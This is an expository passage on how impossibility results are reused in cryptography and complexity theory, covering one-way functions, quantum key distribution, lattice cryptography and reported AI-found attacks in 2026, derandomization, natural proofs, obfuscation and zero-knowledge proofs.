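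Suppose a forger succeeds with probability ε. Someone who knows only a value y = f(x) can use the forger to try to find an input that produces y, as follows.

1. Pick a random string r and compute f(r). Give the forger y and f(r) as if they were Alice's published values, in random order.
2. The forger asks for a signature on one bit. If that signature is r, reveal it. Otherwise, give up.
3. If the forger then signs the other bit, the forged signature is an input that f maps to y.

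The forger cannot tell which of the two values is y, so step 2 works half the time, and the procedure inverts f with probability ε/2. If f is one-way, ε/2 is negligible, and so is ε. The argument applies to every fast forger, including those using methods nobody has thought of. For a message of 256 bits, Alice uses 256 pairs of strings, and the guaranteed chance of inverting f drops to ε/512. Designers must allow for this loss when they choose the length of the strings.

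### A conjecture in place of a theorem

The reduction is a theorem, but nobody has proved that any function is one-way. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, whereas Diffie–Hellman depends on a conjecture that could be false. The main evidence for the conjecture is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and none has published one. The conjecture is false for quantum computers, because Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for discrete logarithms in 1994. A large enough quantum computer would break both Diffie–Hellman and RSA, the other classic public-key system.

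This kind of cryptography therefore does not fully meet the second test for reuse, which requires an impossibility result that is known to hold. It also avoids a limit that Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s. A cipher can hide a message perfectly from an adversary with unlimited computing power only if there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If there are fewer keys, the adversary can decrypt the text with every key and rule out any message that never appears. The security of ciphers with short keys depends on the assumption that the adversary doesn't have time to do this.

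### Protection from a theorem of physics

Quantum key distribution relies on a proved theorem instead. In the version Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, Alice sends Bob single photons and encodes one bit in the polarization of each. She can use the upright basis, where horizontal is 0 and vertical is 1, or the diagonal basis, where the two diagonal directions represent 0 and 1. Anyone who measures a photon in the basis Alice used gets the right bit, but measuring in the other basis gives 0 or 1 with equal probability and changes the photon's polarization to match the result.

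Alice picks a random bit and a random basis for each photon, and Bob picks a random basis for each measurement. Afterwards they publicly announce their bases and keep only the bits for which the bases match. Eve would like to copy every photon, wait for the announcement, and then measure each copy in the correct basis.

The no-cloning theorem, published in 1982, rules this out. Any two quantum states have an overlap, a number s between 0 (perfectly distinguishable) and 1 (identical). Putting both states through the same physical process does not change their overlap, as long as the states include any equipment involved. The overlap of two pairs of particles is the product of the overlaps of their members, so a machine that copied both states would change the overlap from s to s². These are equal only if s is 0 or 1. A horizontal and a diagonal photon have an overlap of about 0.71, so no machine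 can copy both.

The same step shows that Eve cannot learn anything without causing a disturbance. Suppose her equipment leaves a horizontal and a diagonal photon unchanged and keeps a record of each. If the overlap of the two records is r, then s = s × r, so r = 1. The two records are identical, so they do not help her tell the photons apart. Quantum key distribution therefore passes all three tests for reuse, with the no-cloning theorem as protection.

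If Eve measures each photon in a random basis and sends Bob a new photon with the polarization she found, the effect on the bits that Alice and Bob keep is easy to calculate.

| Eve's basis | Probability | Chance that Bob's bit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Alice's | ½ | 0 |
| Different from Alice's | ½ | ½ |

The overall error rate is ½ × ½ = 25%. If Alice and Bob publicly compare 50 of their bits, Eve escapes notice with probability (¾)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million.

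If an eavesdropper intercepts only one photon in ten, the error rate is 2.5%, which can be mistaken for ordinary noise. Alice and Bob therefore use the error rate to estimate how much she might know about the key, then shorten the key enough that she knows almost nothing about the result. In the standard analysis, they have to abandon the key if the rate exceeds about 11%.

The guarantee holds only if the equipment behaves as the proof assumes. In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues used bright light to control the detectors in two commercial systems. An eavesdropper with that control could obtain the key without causing errors. Alice and Bob also have to authenticate their public messages, for the same reason as in Diffie–Hellman.

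### Hard in the worst case, easy on average

Proving that P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture about hardness, would not be enough to prove that ordinary cryptography is secure. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them.

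If P ≠ NP, NP-complete problems have worst-case hardness, meaning that every fast algorithm for such a problem fails on some inputs. Cryptographers need average-case hardness, because people generate keys at random and almost every key has to be hard to break.

Some NP-complete problems are easy on random inputs. One is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Suppose a network has 4,000 points, and a coin flip decides whether each pair is linked. Four points that are all linked to one another need four colours, and any given group of four has a 1 in 64 chance of being fully linked. If we divide the points into 1,000 groups of four, the chance that none is fully linked is (63/64)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 7 million. A program that always answers "no" is therefore almost never wrong on such networks.

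Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based an encryption system on an NP-complete problem in 1978, but its keys came from a special family of instances. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to break the basic version.

Worst-case hardness also failed to protect elections. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under every deterministic voting rule in which at least three candidates can win and no single voter decides the result, a voter can sometimes do better by voting dishonestly. Suppose four people vote for A and four for B, and ties go to A. A ninth voter who likes C best and A least does better by voting for B than by voting honestly for C.

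In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed choosing a voting rule that makes it too hard for a voter to work out a profitable false ballot. They found a fast way to compute such a ballot under many common rules, but they also identified a rule for which the problem is NP-complete. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved that it is also NP-complete for the single transferable vote, which Ireland uses. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick acknowledged in their 1989 paper that good heuristics for manipulation would make their proposal less useful in practice.

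Later researchers found that manipulation is often easy. In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan strengthened the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They showed that with three candidates and random votes, under any rule that treats the candidates alike and is not close to a dictatorship, a random voter who tries a random false ballot gains with non-negligible probability. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel extended the result to more candidates, but their theorem guarantees only a tiny probability, which shrinks with the 30th power of the number of candidates.

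In a 2010 experiment, Toby Walsh tested the single transferable vote on random votes and on votes from real elections. In almost every case, a program could easily find a successful manipulation for a single voter or prove that none existed. Cryptographers can at least choose how to generate their keys, but the designer of a voting rule can't control how people vote.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

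In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds, any of which might be ours, since no one could prove otherwise. He illustrated them with a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to embarrass the young mathematician Gauss with a problem that Gauss cannot solve but Grouse can.

| World | What holds there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as strong | Nothing, because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer is easy to check |
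| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Find a hard problem, but only by spending about as long as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Set hard problems, without knowing the answers |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Set a hard problem whose answer he knows |
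| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Agree on a problem with a favourite student in front of Gauss, so that only Gauss cannot solve it |

Proving P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica, the one of Impagliazzo's five possible worlds in which P = NP. Lamport's signatures work in Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not. Diffie–Hellman key exchange needs Cryptomania, where public-key cryptography is possible, because Alice and Bob start without a shared secret and Eve hears everything they send.

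In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass found a natural problem that is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. The problem is to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within t steps, where t is a polynomial in the string's length. This length is a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. The time limit makes it possible to find the length by trying every program, but that takes exponential time.

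Most n-bit strings have a complexity close to n, by the counting argument from file compression, so a program that always answers "n" is usually nearly right. Liu and Pass therefore require the exact value. One-way functions exist exactly when, for some polynomial p, every fast program gets the value wrong for at least 1/p(n) of n-bit strings.

One half of the proof constructs a one-way function from the hard problem. The function f takes a length ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed.

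1. Suppose someone could invert f on almost all random inputs.
2. To find the complexity of a string z, they would ask for a program of length 1 that prints z, then one of length 2, and so on. The first success would give the answer.
3. The inverter might fail on some strings. But every string z has a program only slightly longer than itself, namely "print z", so a random program prints z with a probability not much below 2⁻ⁿ.
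4. If the inverter failed on a sizeable share of strings, it would therefore fail on a sizeable share of random programs too, contrary to line 1.

The other half uses the fact that one-way functions can generate pseudorandom strings. Because of the equivalence, any proof that one-way functions exist would also settle this question about short descriptions, but the equivalence itself does not prove that they exist.

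### Lattices and worst-case guarantees

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a problem for which worst-case hardness does imply average-case hardness. A lattice is the set of points one can reach from the origin by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors. Finding a short vector in a lattice is easy in two dimensions but appears to be very hard in several hundred. Ajtai described a way to generate random lattices so that any program that finds short vectors in a fair share of them can be turned into one that finds approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. So if finding approximately shortest vectors is hard for even a few lattices, finding short vectors in the random ones is hard too.

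This still doesn't base cryptography on P ≠ NP alone. Ajtai's result relies on the hardness of finding even very rough approximations. Nobody has shown that finding approximations this rough is NP-hard, and there is good evidence that it isn't.

Oded Regev made lattices practical for encryption in 2005 with the learning with errors (LWE) problem. The secret is a list of numbers, such as x = 3 and y = 5, and all calculations keep only the remainder on division by, say, 17. An attacker sees equations that are slightly wrong. The correct value of 4x + 7y is 13, but the published value might be 14, and 2x + 9y might appear as 16 instead of 0. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations by elimination. With hundreds of unknowns, elimination combines the errors until they hide the answer. Regev proved that a fast method for solving random LWE problems would give a fast quantum algorithm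 for finding relatively short vectors in every lattice.

With 256 unknowns, 256 such equations require 65,536 random coefficients. Structured lattices reduce this to 256 by generating every row of coefficients from the first. Each new row shifts the previous one a place to the right and changes the sign of the number that wraps around, so (a, b, c, d) is followed by (−d, a, b, c). This makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster, but the worst-case guarantee covers only lattices with the same kind of symmetry, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

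NIST, the US standards agency, chose structured lattices for two of its main post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA is for signatures. Both use module lattices, which are built from a grid of structured blocks.

### Attacks found with AI in 2026

HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a further NIST signature standard, turned out to have a symmetry that its reviewers had not exploited. To recover a HAWK key, an attacker must find a hidden transformation between two lattices. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that a nontrivial automorphism, a symmetry that preserves the lattice, would reduce this task to finding a short vector in about half as many dimensions. Their reduction did not threaten HAWK at the time because nobody knew of a suitable symmetry.

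Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a scheme that had withstood two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice specialist. For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for attacks, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security, but the scheme would lose much of its appeal. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method.

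In August, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) presented another claimed attack. Because earlier reductions connect the dihedral coset problem to LWE, the algorithm would also have solved LWE quickly on a quantum computer. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a no-go theorem against the method. They knew of no repair that meaningfully gets around the theorem, though they did not claim that none exists. Simon revised the paper in October, but Gupte and colleagues have not withdrawn their result.

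Later that month, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used hardness conjecture about 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis stated that every algorithm for this problem needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly as n × log log n / √(log n). Researchers had derived many other lower bounds from the hypothesis, and all of those derivations now rest on a false premise.

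The refutation has no direct practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Its running time is also far above polynomial, so P ≠ NP and the existence of one-way functions remain plausible. But the method also applies to lattice problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, uses it to derive an attack on some kinds of structured LWE that needs no quantum computer. The attack takes less than exponential time on very large problems, but the document identifies no practical size at which it would beat existing methods.

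A bigger theoretical advance followed on 30 November, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review panel of cryptographers, gives its running time as n to the power O(log n), where n is the size of each block and the number of blocks is fixed. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. When n doubles from 256 to 512, n to the power log₂ n grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while 2ⁿ grows from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

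These figures show only how the formulas grow, because the O(…) hides a large constant. The panel estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, much more than earlier attacks need. The two standards also keep n at 256 and add blocks to reach higher security levels, whereas the speedup applies when n grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of the standards to change nothing for now, but thinks cryptographers should reassess how strong the keys are.

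The same set of papers strengthens the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on the mainstream systems that use them, with or without a quantum computer, and some of its other results strengthened the theoretical basis for their security. The review panel regards this as meaningful evidence that these systems are secure. It also asks AI companies to disclose which systems resisted attack, what they tried, and how much effort they made, because a failed search is weak evidence of a problem's hardness without those details.

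The panel expects the quantum algorithm to improve soon. It still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. It also urges standards bodies to approve more varied designs. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it told organizations to speed up their transition.

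### Undisclosed weaknesses

Some unpublished findings are a more immediate concern. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

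The official statements do not name the affected systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects second-hand reports that point to elliptic curves, which most current versions of Diffie–Hellman use in place of remainders. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source told him that P-256, a very common curve, was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a major cryptographic library, inferred from official guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. Neither claim is confirmed, but if they are right, the form of the discrete logarithm problem that people rely on most is easier than cryptographers believed.

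Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) is considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research. According to Soghoian, who cites Reuters, the agency has already halted the companies' work and has proposed that any further work require security clearances and that the agency see the findings first. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that people come to trust cryptographic systems because they survive repeated attempts to break them. Since nobody can prove that the underlying problems are hard, restricting those attempts or keeping their results secret would limit the evidence that the unbroken systems are safe.

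## Impossibility proofs used inside algorithms

Cryptographers use hard problems to protect secrets. Complexity theorists have also used them to remove the coin flips from randomized algorithms.

### Hard functions in place of coin flips

Some problems have fast randomized algorithms but no known deterministic algorithm that is equally fast. One is polynomial identity testing, the problem of deciding whether an algebraic expression equals zero for all values of its variables. The expression (x + y)(x − y) − x² + y² equals zero everywhere, for example, as multiplying it out shows, but multiplying out a long expression can take exponential time. A randomized algorithm instead evaluates the expression at random numbers from a large range. If the expression is not identically zero, the result is rarely zero, so a few trials almost always settle the question.

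BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time, with at least a ⅔ chance of the right answer on every input. It contains P, and nobody knows whether the two classes are equal. If they are, coin flips never save more than a polynomial amount of time on such problems.

A pseudorandom generator can replace the coin flips in a randomized algorithm. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that fast algorithms cannot distinguish from a random one. If the seed has 20 bits, one can eliminate randomness entirely by running the algorithm with all 2²⁰ seeds, about a million, and taking the majority answer.

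Pseudorandom generators for cryptography have to run quickly and fool adversaries who have much more time than the users. Nisan and Wigderson observed in *Hardness vs. Randomness* that a generator used only to remove an algorithm's coin flips can meet weaker requirements. Trying every seed already takes time exponential in the seed's length, so the generator may take that long too. This gives it time to compute a function f that the algorithms it has to fool cannot compute.

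Nisan and Wigderson measure this weakness with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each circuit handles inputs of one fixed length, and its size is its number of gates. Any fast algorithm can be rewritten as a family of small circuits, one for each input length.

Each output bit of the generator is f applied to a selection of the seed's bits. If the selections shared no bits, the output would be shorter than the seed, so they have to overlap, but only a little. Nisan and Wigderson choose them with polynomials. For example, a 25-bit seed fills a 5 × 5 grid, with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 4. A polynomial q(x) = ax² + bx + c, computed modulo 5, selects the bit in row q(x) of each column x. There are 5³ = 125 such polynomials, so the 25 seed bits give 125 output bits, and any two selections share at most two bits. With a 101 × 101 grid and cubic polynomials,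 10,201 seed bits give about 104 million output bits.

The proof that the output looks random is a reduction. Let n be the number of output bits, and suppose that no circuit with n² gates computes f noticeably better than guessing.

1. Suppose a circuit with n gates can distinguish the generator's output from random bits, so that its probability of answering 1 differs by more than 1/n between the two.
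2. Replace the output bits with random ones, one at a time, starting from the end. After n replacements the probability has changed by more than 1/n, so at least one replacement, say of bit i, changes it by more than 1/n².
3. The circuit therefore reacts differently to right and wrong values of bit i. This makes it possible to predict bit i from the earlier bits with probability above ½ + 1/n².
4. Bit i is f applied to its own selection of seed bits. Fix all the other seed bits. Each earlier output bit now depends on at most log₂ n bits that can still vary, so a table with n entries can supply it.
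5. The predictor and the tables together form a circuit of about n² gates that computes f better than guessing, which contradicts the choice of f.

Steps 2 to 5 are a reconstruction procedure, because they turn any test that breaks the generator into a circuit for f.

The simulation's running time depends on how hard f is. In the table below, f is a function computable in time 2^(O(n)), and to "approximate" f means to compute it correctly on all but a very small share of inputs.

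| Assumption about f | Time to solve any BPP problem without coin flips |
|---|---|
| Polynomial-size circuits cannot approximate f | 2^(n^ε), for every ε > 0 |
| Circuits of size 2^(n^ε) cannot approximate f, for some ε > 0 | 2^((log n)^c), for some constant c |
| Circuits of size 2^(εn) do almost no better than guessing, for some ε > 0 | Polynomial, so P = BPP |

The last assumption requires f to be hard on average. *P = BPP if E requires exponential circuits* (Impagliazzo and Wigderson, 1997) showed that worst-case hardness is enough. If some problem solvable in time 2^(O(n)) needs circuits of size at least 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0, then P = BPP.

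Impagliazzo and Wigderson's proof has to turn a function that circuits sometimes get wrong into one that they can compute barely better than by chance. A standard way is to ask for the XOR of several answers, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the best circuit of a given size gets single answers right 90% of the time, then combining 20 independent guesses gives the right XOR only about 50.6% of the time. Andrew Yao had shown that no somewhat smaller circuit can do much better. But independent questions make the input much longer, so the new function may not be exponentially hard for its input length. Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved that the questions need not be fully independent, and generated them from a short seed.

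Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem needs a lower bound that nobody has proved, for a problem that an ordinary program can solve in exponential time. Chen, Li and Liang (2025), in *Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential-Time Arthur Merlin*, proved a very strong lower bound, but for a class of problems where a randomized verifier gets help from an all-powerful, untrusted prover. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in August 2026 does not affect Impagliazzo and Wigderson's premise, because their hard problem may be much harder than 3-SAT.

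For polynomial identity testing, removing the coin flips also requires proving a lower bound. Kabanets and Impagliazzo, in *Derandomizing Polynomial Identity Tests means proving circuit lower bounds*, showed that a fast deterministic test would imply one of two unproved lower bounds. One of them is that the permanent, a relative of the determinant without minus signs, has no polynomial-size circuits made of additions and multiplications. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson says the recent AI result that excites him most is a lower bound of order n² log log n for the permanent of an n × n matrix. Such a matrix already has n² entries, so this result is still far from a bound larger than every polynomial.

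The generator needs no unproved assumption for constant-depth circuits, whose number of layers does not grow with the input. Johan Håstad had shown that when small circuits of this kind try to compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd), they do almost no better than guessing. Nisan and Wigderson therefore use parity as f. For circuits of depth d, a seed of about (log n)^(2d+6) bits is enough to produce n output bits.

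This version is an example of reuse as protection, with the randomized algorithm as the adversary. If the generator's bits misled the algorithm, the reconstruction procedure would turn the algorithm into a small constant-depth circuit for parity, which Håstad's theorem rules out. This version passes the first test only loosely, because the generator depends on the fact that parity is hard for these circuits, and any other proof of that fact would work equally well.

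### Learning algorithms from lower-bound proofs

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that most proofs of circuit lower bounds contain an efficient algorithm. The algorithm takes a function's truth table, the list of its outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs, and tests for a natural property. Such a property can be checked in time polynomial in the length of the truth table, holds for a non-negligible fraction of all functions, and fails for every function that small circuits can compute.

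- **Constructivity:** the test takes time polynomial in the length of the table.
- **Largeness:** a sizeable share of all functions pass.
- **Usefulness:** every function that small circuits of the given kind can compute fails.

If a particular function passes, these circuits cannot compute it, which is the lower bound.

Razborov and Smolensky's 1987 lower bounds are an example. They concern AC⁰[p], the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits that also have mod-p gates, which check whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by a fixed prime p. Smolensky's proof for odd p uses the fact that each such circuit agrees with a low-degree polynomial on almost all inputs.

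The corresponding test treats functions of n bits as a space with 2ⁿ dimensions. When n is odd, the polynomials of degree below n/2 span exactly half of those dimensions. The test multiplies each of these polynomials by the function f being tested and checks whether the products and the original polynomials together span at least three quarters of the dimensions. If f has a small circuit, it fails the test, because multiplying by f is almost the same as multiplying by a low-degree polynomial, which adds few dimensions. Parity and at least half of all functions pass.

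Razborov and Rudich used natural properties to prove a limit on lower-bound proofs. Each function in a pseudorandom family has a short secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function easily, but nobody without it can distinguish the function from a random one. A natural property against a class of circuits is a test that every function in the class fails and many random functions pass, so it would distinguish any pseudorandom functions in the class from random ones. Cryptographers believe that general small circuits can compute very strong pseudorandom functions. If so, no natural proof can establish strong lower bounds for general circuits, which most attempts to prove P ≠ NP aimed to establish.

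*Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of test to learn an unknown function f in AC⁰[p]. The learner can query f on any input and must produce a circuit that agrees with f on almost all inputs. The method puts f into Nisan and Wigderson's generator, even though the generator is bound to fail because f is easy to compute.

1. Replace f with a harder function h, which combines the values of f on many inputs. Anyone who can compute h slightly better than by guessing can compute f on almost all inputs.
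2. Use h as the hard function in the generator. Read each output string as the truth table of a new, smaller function.
3. Since f has a small AC⁰[p] circuit, so does each of these new functions, because mod-p gates are enough to combine the values of f and to work out which seed bits to select.
4. All the generator's outputs therefore fail the natural property's test, while many random strings pass. The test breaks the generator.
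5. Apply the reconstruction procedure to the test. It needs tables of some values of h, which the learner fills in by asking for values of f. The result is a circuit that computes h slightly better than guessing.
6. Undo step 1 to get a circuit for f.

Step 5 may produce a useless circuit, so the learner repeats the step many times, checks each circuit on random inputs, and keeps the best. Nisan and Wigderson used reconstruction to reach a contradiction, because their f was hard. Here there is no contradiction, and reconstruction produces the circuit the learner needs. Carmosino and colleagues call this a "play-to-lose" argument.

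The learner's running time depends on the strength of the lower bound, because the generator's outputs must be long enough for the test to work. The test for AC⁰[p] rejects functions of ℓ bits that have depth-d circuits with up to about 2^(ℓ^(1/(2d))) gates. The new functions in step 2 have circuits whose size is polynomial in n, so ℓ must be (log n)^(2d), up to a constant factor. The learner takes time polynomial in 2^ℓ, which is quasi-polynomial in n. A natural property that worked against circuits of size 2^(cℓ) would make the learner run in polynomial time.

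This use passes all three tests for reuse, with the proof's mechanism serving as a component. The learner runs the procedure inside the lower-bound proof as a subroutine, the lower bound remains true, and no unproved assumption is needed. Before this, there was no learning algorithm of any kind for AC⁰[p], and this approach is still the only one known, according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026).

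The main limitation is that the learner has to choose which inputs to query. The tables in step 5 need the values of f on groups of closely related inputs, which a random sample would almost never contain. Goldberg and colleagues list as an open problem whether any algorithm can learn AC⁰[p] from random examples in less than exponential time. The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn uniformly at random, so the circuit could be wrong on the inputs that matter most to a user.

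*Agnostic Learning from Tolerant Natural Proofs*, by the same four researchers, extends the method to functions that are only close to the class. *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) extends it to a larger class of constant-depth circuits with more powerful gates. Carmosino and colleagues also hoped to extend it to circuits that count modulo a composite number such as 6. Ryan Williams has proved a lower bound for those circuits, but his proof would have to yield a natural property before the method could use it.

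*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (Oliveira and Santhanam, 2016) also connects learning and lower bounds in the other direction, by showing that a learner for a class of functions gives a natural property against that class. The property is a test that runs the learner on a function's truth table, using the table to answer the learner's queries. The function fails if the learner's circuit predicts it noticeably better than guessing. Every function in the class fails, but almost all others pass, by a counting argument like the one for file compression, since there are far too few small circuits to predict more than a tiny share of all functions.

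Converting a slow learner into a natural property and then back into a learner can make it much faster. Suppose a learner for functions of n bits is only slightly faster than looking up all 2ⁿ values. Oliveira and Santhanam use it to build a natural property for functions of far fewer bits, say m = √n, where even a slow learner takes only about 2^√n steps. Carmosino and colleagues' method turns that property into a learner for the original n-bit functions that takes about 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c. With smaller m, the exponent can be any fixed power of n, however small. The speedup requires a reasonably powerful class of circuits and an original learner that handles circuits of every polynomial size.

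### Functions that no program can hide

An obfuscator makes a program's code unintelligible without changing what the program does. Ideally, having the obfuscated code would be no more useful than being able to run the program on chosen inputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They built functions, each with a secret that nobody can learn from its inputs and outputs but that anyone can extract from any program that computes it.

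A simplified version has three random secrets, a, b and k, each 128 bits long, and two kinds of input.

- On input (1, x), the function returns b if x = a, and 0 otherwise.
- On input (2, Q), where Q is the code of a program, it runs Q on (1, a) for a limited time. It returns k if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has the code of a program P that computes this function, however scrambled, can run P on the input (2, P). Since P returns b on (1, a), the output is k. To get k, someone who can only submit inputs would have to write a program that returns b on (1, a) without knowing a or b, and each attempt has a negligible chance of success.

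As in the halting proof, the crucial step is to give a program its own code. A circuit usually cannot take its whole description as input because its input length is fixed. Barak and colleagues therefore let the user work through the description gate by gate on encrypted values, which requires one-way functions.

### Zero knowledge and simulation

The impossibility of obfuscation has been useful for zero-knowledge proofs, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Alice might want to convince Bob that a network has a valid three-colouring without showing him the one she knows.

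In each round, Alice shuffles the three colours at random and puts the colour of each point in a separate sealed envelope. Bob picks two linked points at random, and Alice opens their envelopes to show that the colours differ. If no valid colouring exists, at least one link must fail this check. In a network with 1,000 links, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/1,000 in each round, so her chance of escaping detection for 10,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 22,000. On a computer, an encryption-like commitment replaces the envelopes.

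Bob sees only two different random colours per round. To prove that he learns nothing from them, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that is not given a colouring but produces a conversation Bob could not distinguish from a real one. The simulator guesses which link Bob will pick, puts different random colours in the two envelopes at its ends, and fills the others arbitrarily. If Bob picks another link, the simulator resets him to the start of the round and tries again. A protocol is zero-knowledge if every efficient verifier has such a simulator. The verifier could then work out anything it learns from Alice on its own, by running the simulator.

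This simulator treats Bob as a black box, since it sends him messages and resets him but never looks at his code. *On Concurrent and Resettable Zero-Knowledge Proofs for NP* (July 2001) reports that all known proofs of zero knowledge worked this way, and that nobody knew how to use the verifier's internals.

Black-box simulators cause a problem if a cheating prover can also reset the verifier, which might be a smart card that restarts in the same state whenever it loses power. A protocol is resettably sound if the verifier still rejects false claims under such attacks. But a prover who can reset the verifier can do everything a black-box simulator can, including producing a convincing conversation without knowing a colouring. So a resettably sound protocol cannot have a black-box simulator, except for easy problems.

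Barak found the first non-black-box simulator in 2001, and for about a decade every later one built on his technique. Bitansky and Paneth, in *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique* (2012), instead used functions that cannot be obfuscated.

1. The verifier picks one of these functions, with secret k, and commits to k.
2. The prover picks an input x. The two run a joint computation that tells the prover the function's value at x, without revealing x to the verifier or k to the prover.
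3. The prover proves that either the original statement is true or the prover knows k, without revealing which.

A cheating prover can reset the verifier and repeat step 2 with many inputs, but it sees only inputs and outputs, so it cannot learn k. The simulator has the verifier's code. By running that code on many inputs, retrying whenever the verifier aborts, it obtains a program that computes the function almost perfectly. It can then extract k from this program and complete step 3 without knowing whether the statement is true.

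The verifier cannot hide k from the simulator by scrambling its code, because Barak and colleagues' theorem applies to every program for the function. If these functions could be perfectly obfuscated, a verifier could hide k and the simulation would fail, so the protocol depends on the theorem. The simulator runs the same extraction procedure that rules out obfuscators. This again reuses the procedure as a component, although the simulator appears only in the proof of security and nobody runs it when using the protocol.

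The protocol needs an extra assumption, that oblivious transfer exists. In oblivious transfer, a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one, without the sender learning which. Bitansky and Paneth need only a version that is secure when both sides follow the rules. Barak's technique relied on collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Neither assumption is known to imply the other.

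Most of the work went into making both sides follow the rules. Each side would usually prove in zero knowledge that it had done so, but here that would require the kind of proof Bitansky and Paneth were trying to build. They found weaker proofs that were sufficient.

They also showed that any resettably sound zero-knowledge protocol of this type gives a family of functions that cannot be obfuscated, so the positive result requires the negative one. In a 2015 journal version, Bitansky and Paneth strengthened the impossibility theorem to cover obfuscators whose output programs are only approximately correct, a case Barak and colleagues had left open. The stronger theorem led to simpler protocols with fewer rounds and weaker assumptions.

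Non-black-box simulation later became useful against quantum computers. A simulator that resets a verifier needs a copy of the verifier's earlier state, but the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state. *Post-quantum Zero Knowledge in Constant Rounds* (2019) avoids this problem with a simulator that uses the verifier's code.

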